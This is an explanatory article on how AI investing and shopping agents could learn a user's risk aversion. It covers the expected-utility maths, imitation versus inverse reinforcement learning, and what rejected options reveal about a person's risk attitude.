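# Learning a person's risk attitudes from their choices and from the options they turned down

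## Risk attitudes and two ways to learn them from behaviour

An AI agent that invests or shops for someone takes risks with that person's money, and people differ a lot in how much risk they will accept. A person's risk attitude is how much average payoff they will give up to avoid or gain uncertainty about the outcome. An agent can ask its user about this, or try to learn it from the record of what the user has bought, sold and held. The second method spares the user an interview, but the agent has to interpret the record.

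Suppose a woman gives an investing agent three years of her trading app history and asks it to look after her savings, with no other instructions. For most of that time she kept about half her money in a stock fund and half in an account that pays a safe rate of interest. The agent has to choose how much to hold in stocks next month, when the market may look quite different, and whether to trade products she has never traded.

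*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses much the same example. The report is about what risk attitude an AI agent should act on and how the agent could acquire it. It was a project of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, with funding from OpenAI.

Brokerages now offer something close to the woman's agent. In September 2026 Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its app that can see a customer's portfolio and trade on the customer's behalf. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put the customer base at roughly 29 million. Customers can also connect their own agents, which can read their positions, balances, transactions, order history and watchlists, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. Customers instruct the in-app agents in plain English. "Buy $200 of Ford stock" needs little interpretation,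 but a standing instruction to look for opportunities overnight doesn't specify how much risk to take. Users can cap the size of trades to limit the damage, but the agent can't learn from a cap which of two permitted trades the user would prefer.

### Expected utility and the risk aversion coefficient

The standard tool for describing a risk attitude is expected utility theory. It starts from a utility function u, which assigns a value to each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of those values, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes:

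EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The person prefers the option with the higher expected utility, and their risk attitude depends only on the shape of the utility function u. If u is a straight line, only the average payoff matters and the person is risk neutral. If u flattens as payoffs rise, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it, and the person will pay to avoid uncertainty. If u gets steeper as payoffs rise, the person likes uncertainty.

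Economists often work with a family of curves that a single number controls, the risk aversion coefficient γ:

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ) if γ ≠ 1, and u(x) = ln x if γ = 1

This is the constant-relative-risk-aversion family. Relative risk aversion is −x·u″(x)/u′(x), which measures how sharply the curve bends relative to the size of the payoff, and in this family it equals γ at every x.

Take a gamble with equal chances of $100 or $25. Its average payoff is $62.50. Its certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person values exactly as much as the gamble, and this depends on γ. At γ = 2 the utility function is −1/x, so the two outcomes have utilities of −0.01 and −0.04, with an average of −0.025. The sure amount with a utility of −0.025 is $40. The same steps give the other rows:

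| γ | Utility function | Certainty equivalent | Average payoff given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | $62.50 | $0 |
| 1 | ln x | $50 | $12.50 |
| 2 | −1/x | $40 | $22.50 |

Someone with γ = 1 would choose the gamble over a sure $45, but someone with γ = 2 would take the $45. As γ rises further, the certainty equivalent falls towards $25, the worst outcome, but never reaches it. Negative values of γ describe risk seekers. For someone with γ = −1, the gamble is worth about $73, which is more than it pays on average.

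Only proportions matter in this family. Multiplying both payoffs by ten, to $1,000 or $250, also multiplies the certainty equivalent at γ = 2 by ten, to $400. But the figures in the table apply the utility function to the payoff alone. Someone with γ = 2 who already has $1,000 and thinks in terms of total wealth compares $1,100 with $1,025, and values the original gamble at about $61, only slightly less than its average payoff. So a value of γ means little unless we know what x in the formula stands for.

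### How much to hold in a risky asset

Trading records contain few coin flips. They mostly contain portfolios, and for those there is a standard rule that goes back to a pair of 1969 papers by the economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Merton:

w = μ / (γσ²)

Here w is the share of wealth in the risky asset, μ is the asset's expected return above the safe rate, and σ is its volatility, the standard deviation of its return. A set of notes from Johns Hopkins University, *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)*, derives the rule by reducing the investor's problem to choosing the w that maximises

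wμ − γw²σ²/2

The expected gain grows in proportion to w, while the penalty for risk grows with the square of w. The first dollars in stocks are therefore worth having whenever μ is positive, but each additional dollar adds less than the one before. The best share is where one more dollar would add nothing, so μ − γwσ² = 0.

Suppose stocks return 4 per cent a year more than the safe account, with a volatility of 20 per cent (σ² = 0.04). An investor with γ = 1 then puts everything in stocks, one with γ = 2 puts in half, and one with γ = 4 puts in a quarter. The woman with the trading app appears to have γ = 2. If so, she values the half-and-half portfolio as much as a certain extra 1 per cent a year on the safe account. Putting everything in stocks would reduce that gain to zero, so she would value it no more than keeping all her money in the safe account, even though stocks pay more on average.

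The volatility is squared because of how risk builds up over time. Elm Wealth's *Merton Share Derivations* (2024) explains that when returns in different periods are independent, the expected return and the variance both grow in proportion to the time invested, whereas the standard deviation grows only with the square root of time. Dividing by the variance cancels out time, so in this model an investor holds the same share in stocks whether the horizon is one year or thirty. The share is also the same at any level of wealth.

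The model relies on strong assumptions, including a constant safe rate, an asset price that follows a random walk with constant volatility, and an investor who rebalances continuously. The Johns Hopkins notes also assume that the investor has no wages and faces no risk except the investment itself. Elm Wealth, an investment firm that recommends the rule, acknowledges that some of these assumptions are unrealistic but defends it as a rule of thumb.

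Merton (1971), in *Optimum Consumption and Portfolio Rules in a Continuous-Time Model*, extended the analysis to many assets. The paper showed that if prices follow this kind of random walk, all investors can do as well with the same two funds as with the full range of assets, whatever their utility functions. When one asset is safe, it can be one of the two funds. So if investors agree about expected returns and risks, we can learn about γ only from how the woman split her money between risky and safe assets, not from which stocks she picked.

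### What curvature leaves out

A curved utility function does not capture all of people's behaviour under risk. Rank-dependent theories also let a cautious person give extra weight to the worse outcomes. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's version, someone might count the $25 as certain and square the 0.5 chance of the other $75, which values the gamble at 25 + 0.25 × 75 = $43.75 with no curvature in utility. A person with γ of about 1.57 and no such weighting would give the gamble the same value. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, people judge outcomes by their distance from a reference point, often the status quo, and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains.

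Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep risk attitudes out of the utility function. They describe Kate, who likes a fashionable restaurant but will not gamble on getting a table, and Tate, who does not mind gambling but dislikes the food there. Both choose a dependable restaurant that takes reservations. An agent that has assigned each of them a single utility for trying the fashionable restaurant cannot tell them apart, and it will go wrong when a guaranteed table comes up, which Kate would want and Tate would not. The danger is smaller with money, because almost everyone prefers more of it. Even so, a γ fitted to someone's trades may reflect several different things about that person.

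### Copying and inferring

An imitation learner is any system trained on a record of someone's behaviour. It can use that record in two quite different ways.

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to copy a person's actions. In supervised learning, a system trains on examples that come with the right answer. Here each example is a situation the person was in, and the right answer is whatever the person did. For the woman's agent, a situation might consist of her balance, her current holdings and recent prices, and the answer would be the order she placed or the fact that she placed none. After training, the system has a rule that maps situations to actions, but nothing in the rule need correspond to γ. If she was cautious, the system's actions will be cautious too, at least in situations like those in the record.

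Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find the reward or utility function that would make an observed sequence of actions a good one, whereas reinforcement learning trains a system to score well on a given reward function. The woman's agent could try values of γ until it finds one that makes her actual holdings sensible choices, then pick new investments that do well by the resulting utility function. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the attraction as the learner's ability to extrapolate to contexts in which it never saw the person act.

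Suppose the volatility of stocks was 20 per cent throughout the woman's three years and then rises to 25 per cent, with μ still at 4 per cent. A learner that has inferred γ = 2 uses the share rule to compute 0.04 / (2 × 0.0625) and cuts her stock holding from 50 to 32 per cent. The volatility of her whole portfolio falls from 10 to 8 per cent, because stocks now offer less return per unit of risk and the rule therefore prescribes less risk overall. A system that copies her past choices has only examples of her holding half in stocks, so it will most likely go on holding half.

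Which learner serves her better depends on why she held half in stocks. If she weighed return against risk roughly as the model assumes, the inferring learner has learned her attitude to risk, while the copying learner has learned only a habit. But if, say, a relative once told her that half in stocks is about right and she never thought about volatility, then γ = 2 fits her record by accident, and the copying learner better predicts what she would do next. The inferring learner also had to assume that she expected stocks to beat the safe account by 4 per cent before it could estimate γ. The copying learner needs no such assumption, which is an advantage as long as the future resembles the record.

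### Matching the data to the method

Clatterbuck and colleagues divide calibrating an agent to its user into three steps: get evidence about how the user behaves or judges under uncertainty, fit a model of the underlying risk attitude, and use the model to choose actions the user will approve of. They doubt that any existing theory of risk is good enough to serve as the fixed form of that model, and they expect machine learning to do better by fitting each user more flexibly. This makes the evidence more important, and in their account each method of learning is paired with a particular kind of evidence.

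Imitation learning uses observed behaviour, the choices that a user actually made. Prompting uses self-report. The user tells the agent in ordinary words how cautious to be, or the agent infers this from conversation, for example from someone who keeps asking about worst cases. Preference modelling uses ratings. The user compares options, which in research on risk are usually lotteries, and the system learns a reward function that predicts the answers. These categories overlap, since rating an option is itself a piece of behaviour, and the authors expect advanced agents to combine all three methods. They propose starting from coarse risk classes rather than a finely fitted model, based on evidence about how reliable each kind of data is.

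A prior question is whether an agent should match its user's risk attitude at all. The report contrasts a proxy, which acts on the user's own risk attitude, with an off-the-shelf tool, whose risk attitude the developer sets or tightly constrains. A trading history matters most to someone building a proxy.

One clear strength of the history for that purpose is that it records the same kind of actions as the agent will take. Clatterbuck and colleagues also want behavioural data to cover varied circumstances and to include both successful and unsuccessful choices, as well as the options the user decided against. Asking people afterwards is a poor way to learn about those options, because people easily forget them. An app can do better by storing the prices of the other stocks the woman could have bought on a given day.

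Still, she may not have thought about every stock she could have bought. The authors warn that a system can err in either direction, by missing alternatives the user weighed or by assuming comparisons the user never made. An agent that has to ask before each trade, as Robinhood's agents do by default, would at least know which of its proposals she had seen and turned down.

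## Copying a user's trades and purchases

Behavioural cloning needs no theory of why a person acted. It doesn't even assume that the person's actions were optimal, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour.

### From a record to a rule

If a man has used a trading app for four years, the first step in copying his trades is to turn his record into pairs, with one state and one action for each day. The state is whatever the app stored about his situation, including the market's recent volatility, and the action is to buy, sell or do nothing. The data has to include the days when he did nothing, because a system trained only on days with orders will learn to trade every day.

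The second step is to choose a family of possible rules. Write π_θ(a | s) for the probability that a rule gives to action a in state s, where θ stands for the rule's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. Training searches for the θ that maximises the log-likelihood of the record:

ℓ(θ) = Σ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

The sum runs over all days t. *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (Tang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for online shoppers, with a minus sign because it is treated as a loss to minimise. The state in this paper is the page the shopper is looking at plus the session history.

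Suppose the record includes 100 days on which stocks fell by more than 1 per cent. The man bought on 70 of them, did nothing on 25 and sold on 5. A rule that treats all these days alike only has to set three probabilities, and its log-likelihood is

70 log p(buy) + 25 log p(nothing) + 5 log p(sell)

This score is highest, at about −74.6, when the probabilities equal his actual frequencies of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A rule that gives each action a probability of one third scores −109.9. A rule that puts 90 per cent on buying and 5 per cent on each alternative scores −97.2, because it gives only 5 per cent to what he did on the 25 quiet days. Unlike these rules, a neural network pools information across similar days, so it can produce probabilities for a day that doesn't exactly match any in the record.

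The last step is to apply the rule to a new day's state, which gives a probability for each action, and use these probabilities to choose an order. The system can choose in two ways, neither of which is obviously right for someone's savings. If it always takes the most likely action, it will buy after every fall, although the man bought after only 70 in 100. If it draws an action at random with the learned probabilities, it will match his frequencies, but it will also sell after 5 falls in 100, even if his five sales were accidental.

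A rule can respond only to what the state contains. In *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?*, Muni, Derman and colleagues object that standard methods assume people act on their current state alone, when people also react to past experience. Suppose the man tends to sell when his account has fallen from $12,000 to $10,000, but not when it has risen from $8,000 to $10,000. If the state includes only the current balance and today's prices, the clone can't distinguish these cases and will learn an average of his two reactions. Adding his past balances to the state would fix this.

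Muni and colleagues also object that standard methods assume people maximise expected returns, and so miss some policies that are optimal for a risk-sensitive person. The log-likelihood above doesn't make that assumption, because it doesn't involve returns.

### When volatility changes

Suppose the man kept 60 per cent of his money in stocks throughout the four years. Stocks had an expected excess return (μ) of 5 per cent over the safe rate and a volatility (σ) of 18 per cent. Then volatility rises to 30 per cent while μ stays the same.

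The clone has no data from a market like this. A rule that holds 60 per cent at every level of volatility fits the record perfectly, and so does a rule that holds 60 per cent until volatility reaches 25 per cent and then sells everything. Both have the same log-likelihood, so the clone's behaviour depends on how the software's family of rules extrapolates rather than on anything known about the man. In practice, the clone will probably stay near 60 per cent.

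If we assume for now that a holding reveals γ through the share rule w = μ / (γσ²), the holding in the calm years implies a γ of 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.0324), or about 2.6. With the same γ and volatility at 30 per cent, the rule gives a stock share of about 22 per cent.

| | Share in stocks | Volatility of the whole portfolio | Value to the man, relative to the safe account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm market (σ = 18%) | 60% | 10.8% | +1.5% a year |
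| Volatile market (σ = 30%), clone | 60% | 18% | −1.2% a year |
| Volatile market (σ = 30%), share rule | 22% | 6.5% | +0.5% a year |

The last column, wμ − γw²σ²/2, is the certain extra return he would value as much as the portfolio. If the inferred γ is right, any stock holding above about 43 per cent is worse for him than holding no stocks. That includes the clone's portfolio, even though it earns 3 per cent a year more than the safe account on average.

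A few volatile months in the record would help the clone more than many extra calm years. If the man had once lived through a market like this and cut his holding to a fifth, the clone could copy that without γ. Rawat and Rust make the same distinction in economics, where models that only summarise past behaviour can predict the effect of a new policy if the policy has varied enough in the past. Denmark's tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied, so economists can learn little from past sales about what a large cut would do. In the study Rawat and Rust describe, economists therefore estimated what car buyers want and then computed how buyers would behave under different taxes.

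Even in a calm market, a clone can reach states it wasn't trained on. It trains on situations that the man's own actions led to, but once it starts trading, it faces situations that its own orders have produced. If it buys on a few days when he would have waited, it may end up with 70 per cent in stocks, and the record has no example of what he would do next. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in language models that simulate shoppers. In standard training, the model always continues from text in the real record, but in use it continues from its own output, including any errors. The paper's remedy is to train the model on responses it has generated itself, with a second model as a teacher. A simpler partial fix for the investor's clone is to define the action as a target share in stocks instead of an order, so that if the clone overshoots one day, it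 will aim for 60 per cent again the next.

### Habits and mistakes

Copying is often enough. An agent gains little from a utility function if its user orders the same coffee every month and puts $300 into the same fund every payday. Copying also suits people who want an agent to preserve their habits as an end in itself. An investor who never buys tobacco shares may have a reason unrelated to risk. An agent that copies the investor will avoid them too, given enough examples, but one that knows only the investor's risk aversion, γ, might buy a tobacco company because its return looks good for its risk.

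But a clone copies mistakes along with preferences. The log-likelihood gives a panicked sale as much weight as a carefully planned one. Tang and colleagues point out that shoppers accidentally scroll too far and immediately scroll back, and a model trained to match every step also learns these accidents. Errors matter more when an agent controls money. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that some users have reckless or negligent attitudes to risk, which they give as one reason an agent shouldn't defer to its user completely. Distinguishing a mistake from an unusual preference requires more evidence than the record of a person's choices.

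### Predicting the trades of 80 investors

*Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can reproduce the decisions of particular investors. The researchers recruited 80 volunteers to trade US securities with virtual money at real market prices, and collected data for three months. The volunteers could buy, sell or do nothing. The researchers recorded more than 230,000 interactions, including trades, news browsing and stock lookups.

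Seven language models then had to predict, at the close of the market, whether each participant would trade on the next trading day and, if so, whether they would buy, sell or do both. The models also had to name up to five securities for each side and explain their predictions. For each prediction, a model received a profile of the participant's longer-term behaviour, their trades and app activity from the last seven trading days, their current holdings and information about the market. Each day's real events went into the next prediction, so the models' errors couldn't build up. The aim was the same as in behavioural cloning, but this was not cloning in the strict sense because the models received each person's record in the prompt and were not trained on it.

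They compared the models with a very simple baseline, which predicts a trade tomorrow if the participant traded today and no trade otherwise. Across 1,239 predictions, no model reliably beat it at predicting whether someone would trade:

| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of actual trading days it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no trade | 75.22% | 0% |
| Predict a trade if the participant traded today | 79.82% | 51.79% |
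| GPT-5.6-Sol (most accurate model) | 79.18% | 34.85% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 78.05% | 59.28% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 68.60% | 76.55% |

Participants did nothing on about three quarters of the days, so a model can get a high accuracy by rarely predicting a trade, as GPT-5.6-Sol did. GPT-5.6-Luna predicted trades on 26.6 per cent of days, close to the true 24.8 per cent, but it missed about two in five of the days on which people traded and predicted trades on other days when they did nothing.

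The models did no better on the content of the trades. On days when participants traded, the best model correctly predicted whether they would buy, sell or do both 42.02 per cent of the time, compared with 41.37 per cent for always guessing "both". The best models' five picks included at least one security the participant bought on 40.7 per cent of buying days, and at least one they sold on 42.9 per cent of selling days. The researchers had given the models a list of candidates drawn from each person's holdings, recent trades and recently viewed securities. The list contained a right answer on 73.31 per cent of buying days and 91.92 per cent of selling days, so the models' misses on selling days came mostly from choosing badly from the list.

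He and colleagues then withheld one kind of information at a time from GPT-5.6-Sol. Without recent trades, its accuracy at predicting whether someone would trade fell by 23.49 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 13.65 to 33.00). Removing any other kind changed accuracy by no more than 1.40 points. The model seems to have relied on much the same pattern as the baseline, which would explain why it didn't do better. Removing the long-term profile lowered accuracy by only 0.23 points, though it changed the list of securities in 60.4 per cent of cases.

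Each participant also rated one of GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for how well it matched their usual strategy, but only 2.43 for how well it matched their reasons for the particular decision. Over half gave a 4 or 5 for strategy. For reasons, only 15 per cent gave a 4 and nobody gave a 5. An explanation such as "this person often moves in and out of short-term positions" can be true of someone without explaining a particular decision. Because each person rated only one explanation, we can't tell how consistent the gap is for any individual.

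The study provides little direct evidence about risk attitudes because it didn't estimate them. The profiles did have a section on risk behaviour. According to one, a participant had 95 per cent of their capital invested on average and held losing positions 1.21 times as long as winning ones, a habit that a clone would copy whether or not it was deliberate. But the main tests measured other things. An investor with γ = 1 and an investor with γ = 4 can both trade every day, so predicting when someone trades reveals little about γ. A model can also predict the wrong stock without being wrong about the person's risk attitude, since many stocks carry similar risks.

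The size of a position is more informative, but the researchers didn't have the models predict it. When they simulated whole portfolios, they filled in the amounts using typical sizes from the participants' own trades. They give examples from two people whose trading days the model had predicted about equally well. One simulated portfolio returned 3.5 per cent when the real one returned 1.7 per cent. The other lost 8.4 per cent when the real one gained 11.0 per cent. Predicting when someone trades therefore doesn't guarantee similar returns, but two cases can't show how often the returns differ, and the gap may come from the choice of stocks rather than the level of risk. The participants were also trading with play money. If that made them bolder, even a perfect copy of their behaviour would take too much risk with their savings.

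### Predicting a shopper's next action

Researchers have done more work on imitating individual shoppers, partly because a shopping website can record every click. In *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked Amazon customers to install a browser plugin and shop as usual for four weeks. They collected 692 sessions from 51 people. From surveys and optional interviews, they built a persona for each shopper that describes their background, personality and shopping habits. Pop-ups occasionally asked shoppers why they had just done something.

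The researchers then gave four language models part of a session and asked for the shopper's next action. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the shopper's action exactly, including the button or the search text. GPT-4.1 did best, with 21.51 per cent correct. It got 22.06 per cent without the persona, so the description of the shopper didn't help it on this measure.

Training on real sessions helps much more. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used ShopCART, a larger set of Amazon data with 31,865 sessions from 3,526 users. The best prompted model got 11.86 per cent of actions right. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 17.26 per cent after supervised training on the real sessions and on reasons that another model had generated for each action. This training, a form of behavioural cloning, captured some very specific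 habits. When a shopper searched for "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling, the clone predicted the corrected search, while a prompted Claude model predicted a click on a product. The prompted models also bought far too often, whereas only about 14 per cent of the real sessions ended in a purchase. Lu and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned these models to complete tasks.

*Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a second paper using the OPeRA data, added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for matching the shopper's actual action. This raised accuracy from 35.14 to 39.58 per cent. *Shop-R1* (2025) also found on OPeRA that prompting performed worst, supervised training much better, and adding reinforcement learning best.

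*Customer-R1* tests whether its system imitates a particular person or just an average shopper. Removing the persona lowered the accuracy of next-action predictions by less than 2 points, but giving the model another shopper's persona lowered it by more than 10, so the model did use the persona. The persona mattered more for predicting whether a session would end in a purchase, where removing it lowered the model's score from 79.45 to 59.73 out of 100. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) reports that personas inferred by a model, rather than taken from interviews, also improved next-action predictions in a test with 15 OPeRA shoppers.

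The highest score so far comes from *ShopMind* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reached 41.22 per cent on OPeRA and 31.29 per cent on ShopCART. A language model writes down what the shopper seems to believe, intend and be unsure about, and updates this description as the session goes on. The system then simulates the next few steps for several possible actions and picks one with help from a second model trained on real sessions. This is closer to inferring the shopper's mental state than to cloning their behaviour, but the inferred state is a written description and contains no utility function.

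| System | What it learned from | Exact next action on OPeRA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt only | 7.32% |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompt only | 21.51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised training on real sessions | 35.14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | The same, plus reinforcement learning | 39.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | The same, but with another shopper's persona | 28.94% |
| ShopMind | Inferred mental states, plus a second model trained on real sessions | 41.22% |

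Small differences between papers' results mean little here. When Hou and colleagues re-ran the *Customer-R1* method on OPeRA, they got 27.82 per cent, well below the original result.

None of these studies measured risk attitudes, and next-action accuracy is a poor substitute. In the filtered OPeRA data, only 321 of 5,856 actions were clicks on a purchase button. Most of the rest were browsing, such as reading reviews, searching and choosing product options. A model could predict most of the browsing correctly and still misjudge whether someone would buy a refurbished laptop without a warranty. In ShopMind's comparison on ShopCART, the Customer-R1 method had the second-best accuracy but predicted no purchases correctly.

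High accuracy on old sessions also doesn't guarantee a realistic reaction to something new. Zhao and colleagues collected 64,729 sessions from 11,010 users of a large Asian shopping platform. The platform had tested a new way of ranking products in a real experiment, so the researchers could check whether simulated shoppers changed their clicking as much as real ones did. Their system predicted 32.04 per cent of next actions correctly and reproduced 71 per cent of the real change. The *Customer-R1* method was nearly as accurate, at 31.14 per cent, but reproduced only 19 per cent of the change. Two GPT-6 models produced changes about 1.6 and 2.2 times as large as the real one.

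This resembles the investor whose clone keeps 60 per cent in stocks when volatility jumps. But copying may not be the only cause of the weak reactions, because the trained systems all started from the same small model, which barely reacted to the new ranking even before training on shoppers.

Simulated shoppers are especially unreliable when the real person doesn't buy. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with verified purchase outcomes and found that the errors were concentrated among people who eventually bought nothing. In the first OPeRA tests, 40 of the 902 actions were shoppers leaving the site, and two of the four models never predicted that anyone would leave. These errors matter because someone who looks at the refurbished laptop, reads that there is no warranty and closes the page may have revealed more about their attitude to risk than someone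 who reorders coffee.

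## What a rejected option reveals about risk aversion

Suppose a record shows only that a man took a gamble with equal chances of $100 or $25. Every value of γ fits this entry, because even a very cautious person would take the gamble if the only alternative were a sure $20. A learner can't infer anything about the man's risk attitude without a record of what he turned down.

This follows from what it means to choose something. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, start from the standard model, in which a person takes an option only if its utility is at least as high as that of every other option they are choosing from. With risky options, the relevant utility is expected utility:

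EU(chosen option) ≥ EU(rejected option), for every rejected option

If the man's utility function belongs to the constant-relative-risk-aversion family, γ is the only unknown in these inequalities. Five rejected options give one inequality on γ each, so a record of only the chosen option gives none. Barseghyan and colleagues write that when someone has only one option, the choice "reveals nothing about her preferences".

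### Turning choices into bounds

Suppose the man turns down the gamble for a sure $50. The gamble's certainty equivalent is $50 at γ = 1 and falls as γ rises, so his γ must be at least 1. On another day he takes the same gamble over a sure $40. The gamble's certainty equivalent is $40 at γ = 2, so his γ must also be at most 2, which puts it between 1 and 2.

The same calculation works for other sure amounts:

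| Sure amount offered | If he takes the sure amount | If he takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | γ is at least 0.2 | γ is at most 0.2 |
| $50 | γ is at least 1 | γ is at most 1 |
| $40 | γ is at least 2 | γ is at most 2 |
| $30 | γ is at least 4.8 | γ is at most 4.8 |
| $26 | γ is at least 18.7 | γ is at most 18.7 |
| $20 | No γ fits | Every γ fits |

Rejecting a sure $20 gives the learner no information about γ, because the gamble always pays at least $25. Rejecting a sure $26 gives very little, because it rules out only people far more cautious than anyone the learner is likely to encounter.

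### Why there is usually one cutoff

Each row of the table has a single cutoff for risk aversion. Everyone below it prefers the gamble, and everyone above it prefers the sure amount. Economists call this the single-crossing property. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, define it to mean that the preference between two options switches at only one value of the risk aversion coefficient. Without this property, a choice might not give a simple upper or lower bound on a person's risk aversion.

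The property also holds for many pairs in which both options are risky. Suppose the man can choose between the original gamble and a milder one, with equal chances of $70 or $40. Taking the original gamble gains him $30 in the good outcome and costs him $15 in the bad one. He will prefer it if

u(100) − u(70) > u(40) − u(25)

At γ = 0, the comparison is 30 against 15, so he takes the original gamble. At γ = 1, it is ln(100/70) ≈ 0.36 against ln(40/25) ≈ 0.47, so he takes the milder one.

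At a payoff of x, one more dollar adds about x^(−γ) to utility. Raising γ by δ multiplies this by x^(−δ), which is smaller for larger payoffs, so every dollar between $70 and $100 loses a larger fraction of its value than any dollar between $25 and $40. Once the possible loss outweighs the possible gain, it therefore does so at every higher γ, and he can't switch back. The two gambles are equally good at a γ of about 0.72.

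Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, give an example with unequal probabilities. A gamble pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise, and the alternative is $5 for certain. The gamble pays $6.90 on average, but only people whose risk aversion γ is below 0.19 prefer it. Someone who takes the $5 may therefore be only slightly risk averse.

Some pairs of gambles have more than one cutoff. Suppose two gambles each have three equally likely payoffs: $30, $30 and $120 for the first, and $25, $70 and $80 for the second. A risk-neutral person prefers the first, which pays more on average. People with γ between about 0.2 and 4.6 prefer the second. People with higher γ prefer the first again because its worst payoff is $5 higher. Choosing the first gamble is therefore evidence that someone is either nearly risk neutral or very cautious. A learner can still use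 this choice, but must treat both ranges of γ as possible.

### The same purchase beside different alternatives

Now suppose the man considers three options together: the $100-or-$25 gamble, the $70-or-$40 gamble and the sure $50. Whichever he takes, he rejects the other two, so each choice gives two inequalities:

| Option taken | Inequalities from the two rejections | What γ must be |
|---|---|---|
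| $100 or $25 | At most 0.72 (milder gamble); at most 1 (sure $50) | Below about 0.72 |
| $70 or $40 | At least 0.72 (original gamble); at most 2.5 (sure $50) | Between about 0.72 and 2.5 |
| Sure $50 | At least 1 (original gamble); at least 2.5 (milder gamble) | Above about 2.5 |

Choosing the sure $50 when the original gamble was the only alternative showed that γ was at least 1, but choosing it when the milder gamble was also available shows that γ is at least about 2.5. A man with γ = 1.5 would take the $50 in the first case and the milder gamble in the second. If the record includes only his choice of the $50, a learner that wrongly assumes he also turned down the milder gamble will infer that he is much more cautious than he is.

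An extra option doesn't always add information. If the milder gamble is replaced with one that has equal chances of $60 or $40, nobody with a utility function in this family would take the new gamble. It pays $50 on average, so any risk-averse person prefers the sure $50 to it, and anyone who likes risk prefers the original gamble. If the man takes the original gamble from this set, rejecting the sure $50 shows that his γ is at most 1, while rejecting the new gamble shows only that it is at most about 1.1. In their paper on limited consideration, Barseghyan and colleagues show that if single crossing holds and none of three options is worse than another at every γ, the middle option in order of risk is either the best for a range of γ or, ties aside, never the best, as with the new gamble.

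### Which rejections are most informative

After his first two choices, the man's γ is between 1 and 2. Offering him the gamble against a sure $50 or a sure $40 again would teach the learner nothing new. Offering a sure $44.44 instead would halve the range whichever option he chose, because its cutoff is 1.5. Three more well-chosen offers after that would narrow the range to a sixteenth of its current width.

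A rejected option is generally most informative when the user finds it nearly as good as the chosen one, because its cutoff then lies near the user's own γ. People are also most likely to choose wrongly when two options are this close, so a learner needs to allow for mistakes.

Prices can move a cutoff in the same way. Suppose a shopper has $2,000 and wants a laptop that has a 10 per cent chance of failing and costing her $500. A full warranty is worth $50 on average. If we apply the utility function to the money she has left, apart from the price of the laptop itself, the cutoffs are:

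| Price of the warranty | She buys it only if γ is at least |
|---|---|
| $50 | 0 |
| $60 | 1.4 |
| $70 | 2.6 |
| $80 | 3.6 |

If she buys the warranty at $60 and refuses it at $70 on a similar purchase, her γ is between 1.4 and 2.6. If she refuses it at $300, we learn almost nothing. To get these numbers, we assume that she knows how often the laptop fails. If she thinks it never does, we learn nothing about her risk attitude when she refuses the warranty, whatever its price.

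Two options can also be close in value without being informative. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, describe how to build such a pair by adding a little risk to only the best outcome of a gamble. For example, the $100 in the original gamble might become equal chances of $110 or $90. Every risk-averse person prefers the original, so rejecting the altered version shows only that γ is at least 0. The two certainty equivalents differ by about 12 cents at γ = 1, 8 cents at γ = 2 and less than half a cent at γ = 5, because very cautious people care mainly about the $25, which is the same in both gambles. Keffert and Schweizer conclude that such pairs are poor tests of how risk averse someone is. They find that comparing a sure amount with a gamble is a better test, as is comparing two gambles that each have two outcomes with the same probabilities,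 at least in this family of utility functions. In these comparisons, the preference for the safer option keeps getting stronger as γ rises.

### When the inequalities contradict one another

Suppose the man chooses the gamble over a sure $50 on Monday, then chooses a sure $40 over the same gamble on Tuesday. The first choice requires γ to be at most 1, and the second requires it to be at least 2. The choices would conflict under any formula for utility, because valuing the gamble at $50 or more on Monday and $40 or less on Tuesday would mean he likes $40 at least as much as $50, if his preferences stayed the same. He may have made a mistake, or his attitude to risk may have changed overnight.

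Other contradictions can come from the learner's assumptions. Suppose the person takes the $100-or-$25 gamble over a sure $50, which implies a γ of at most 1. He then takes a sure $450 over a gamble ten times larger, with equal chances of $1,000 or $250, which implies a γ of at least about 1.45. No single γ fits both choices if the utility function applies only to the payoffs. But if he already has $1,000 and thinks in terms of total wealth, γ = 5 explains both. He accepts the small gamble because it hardly changes his wealth. The large one could double his wealth or raise it by only a quarter, so he prefers the sure amount.

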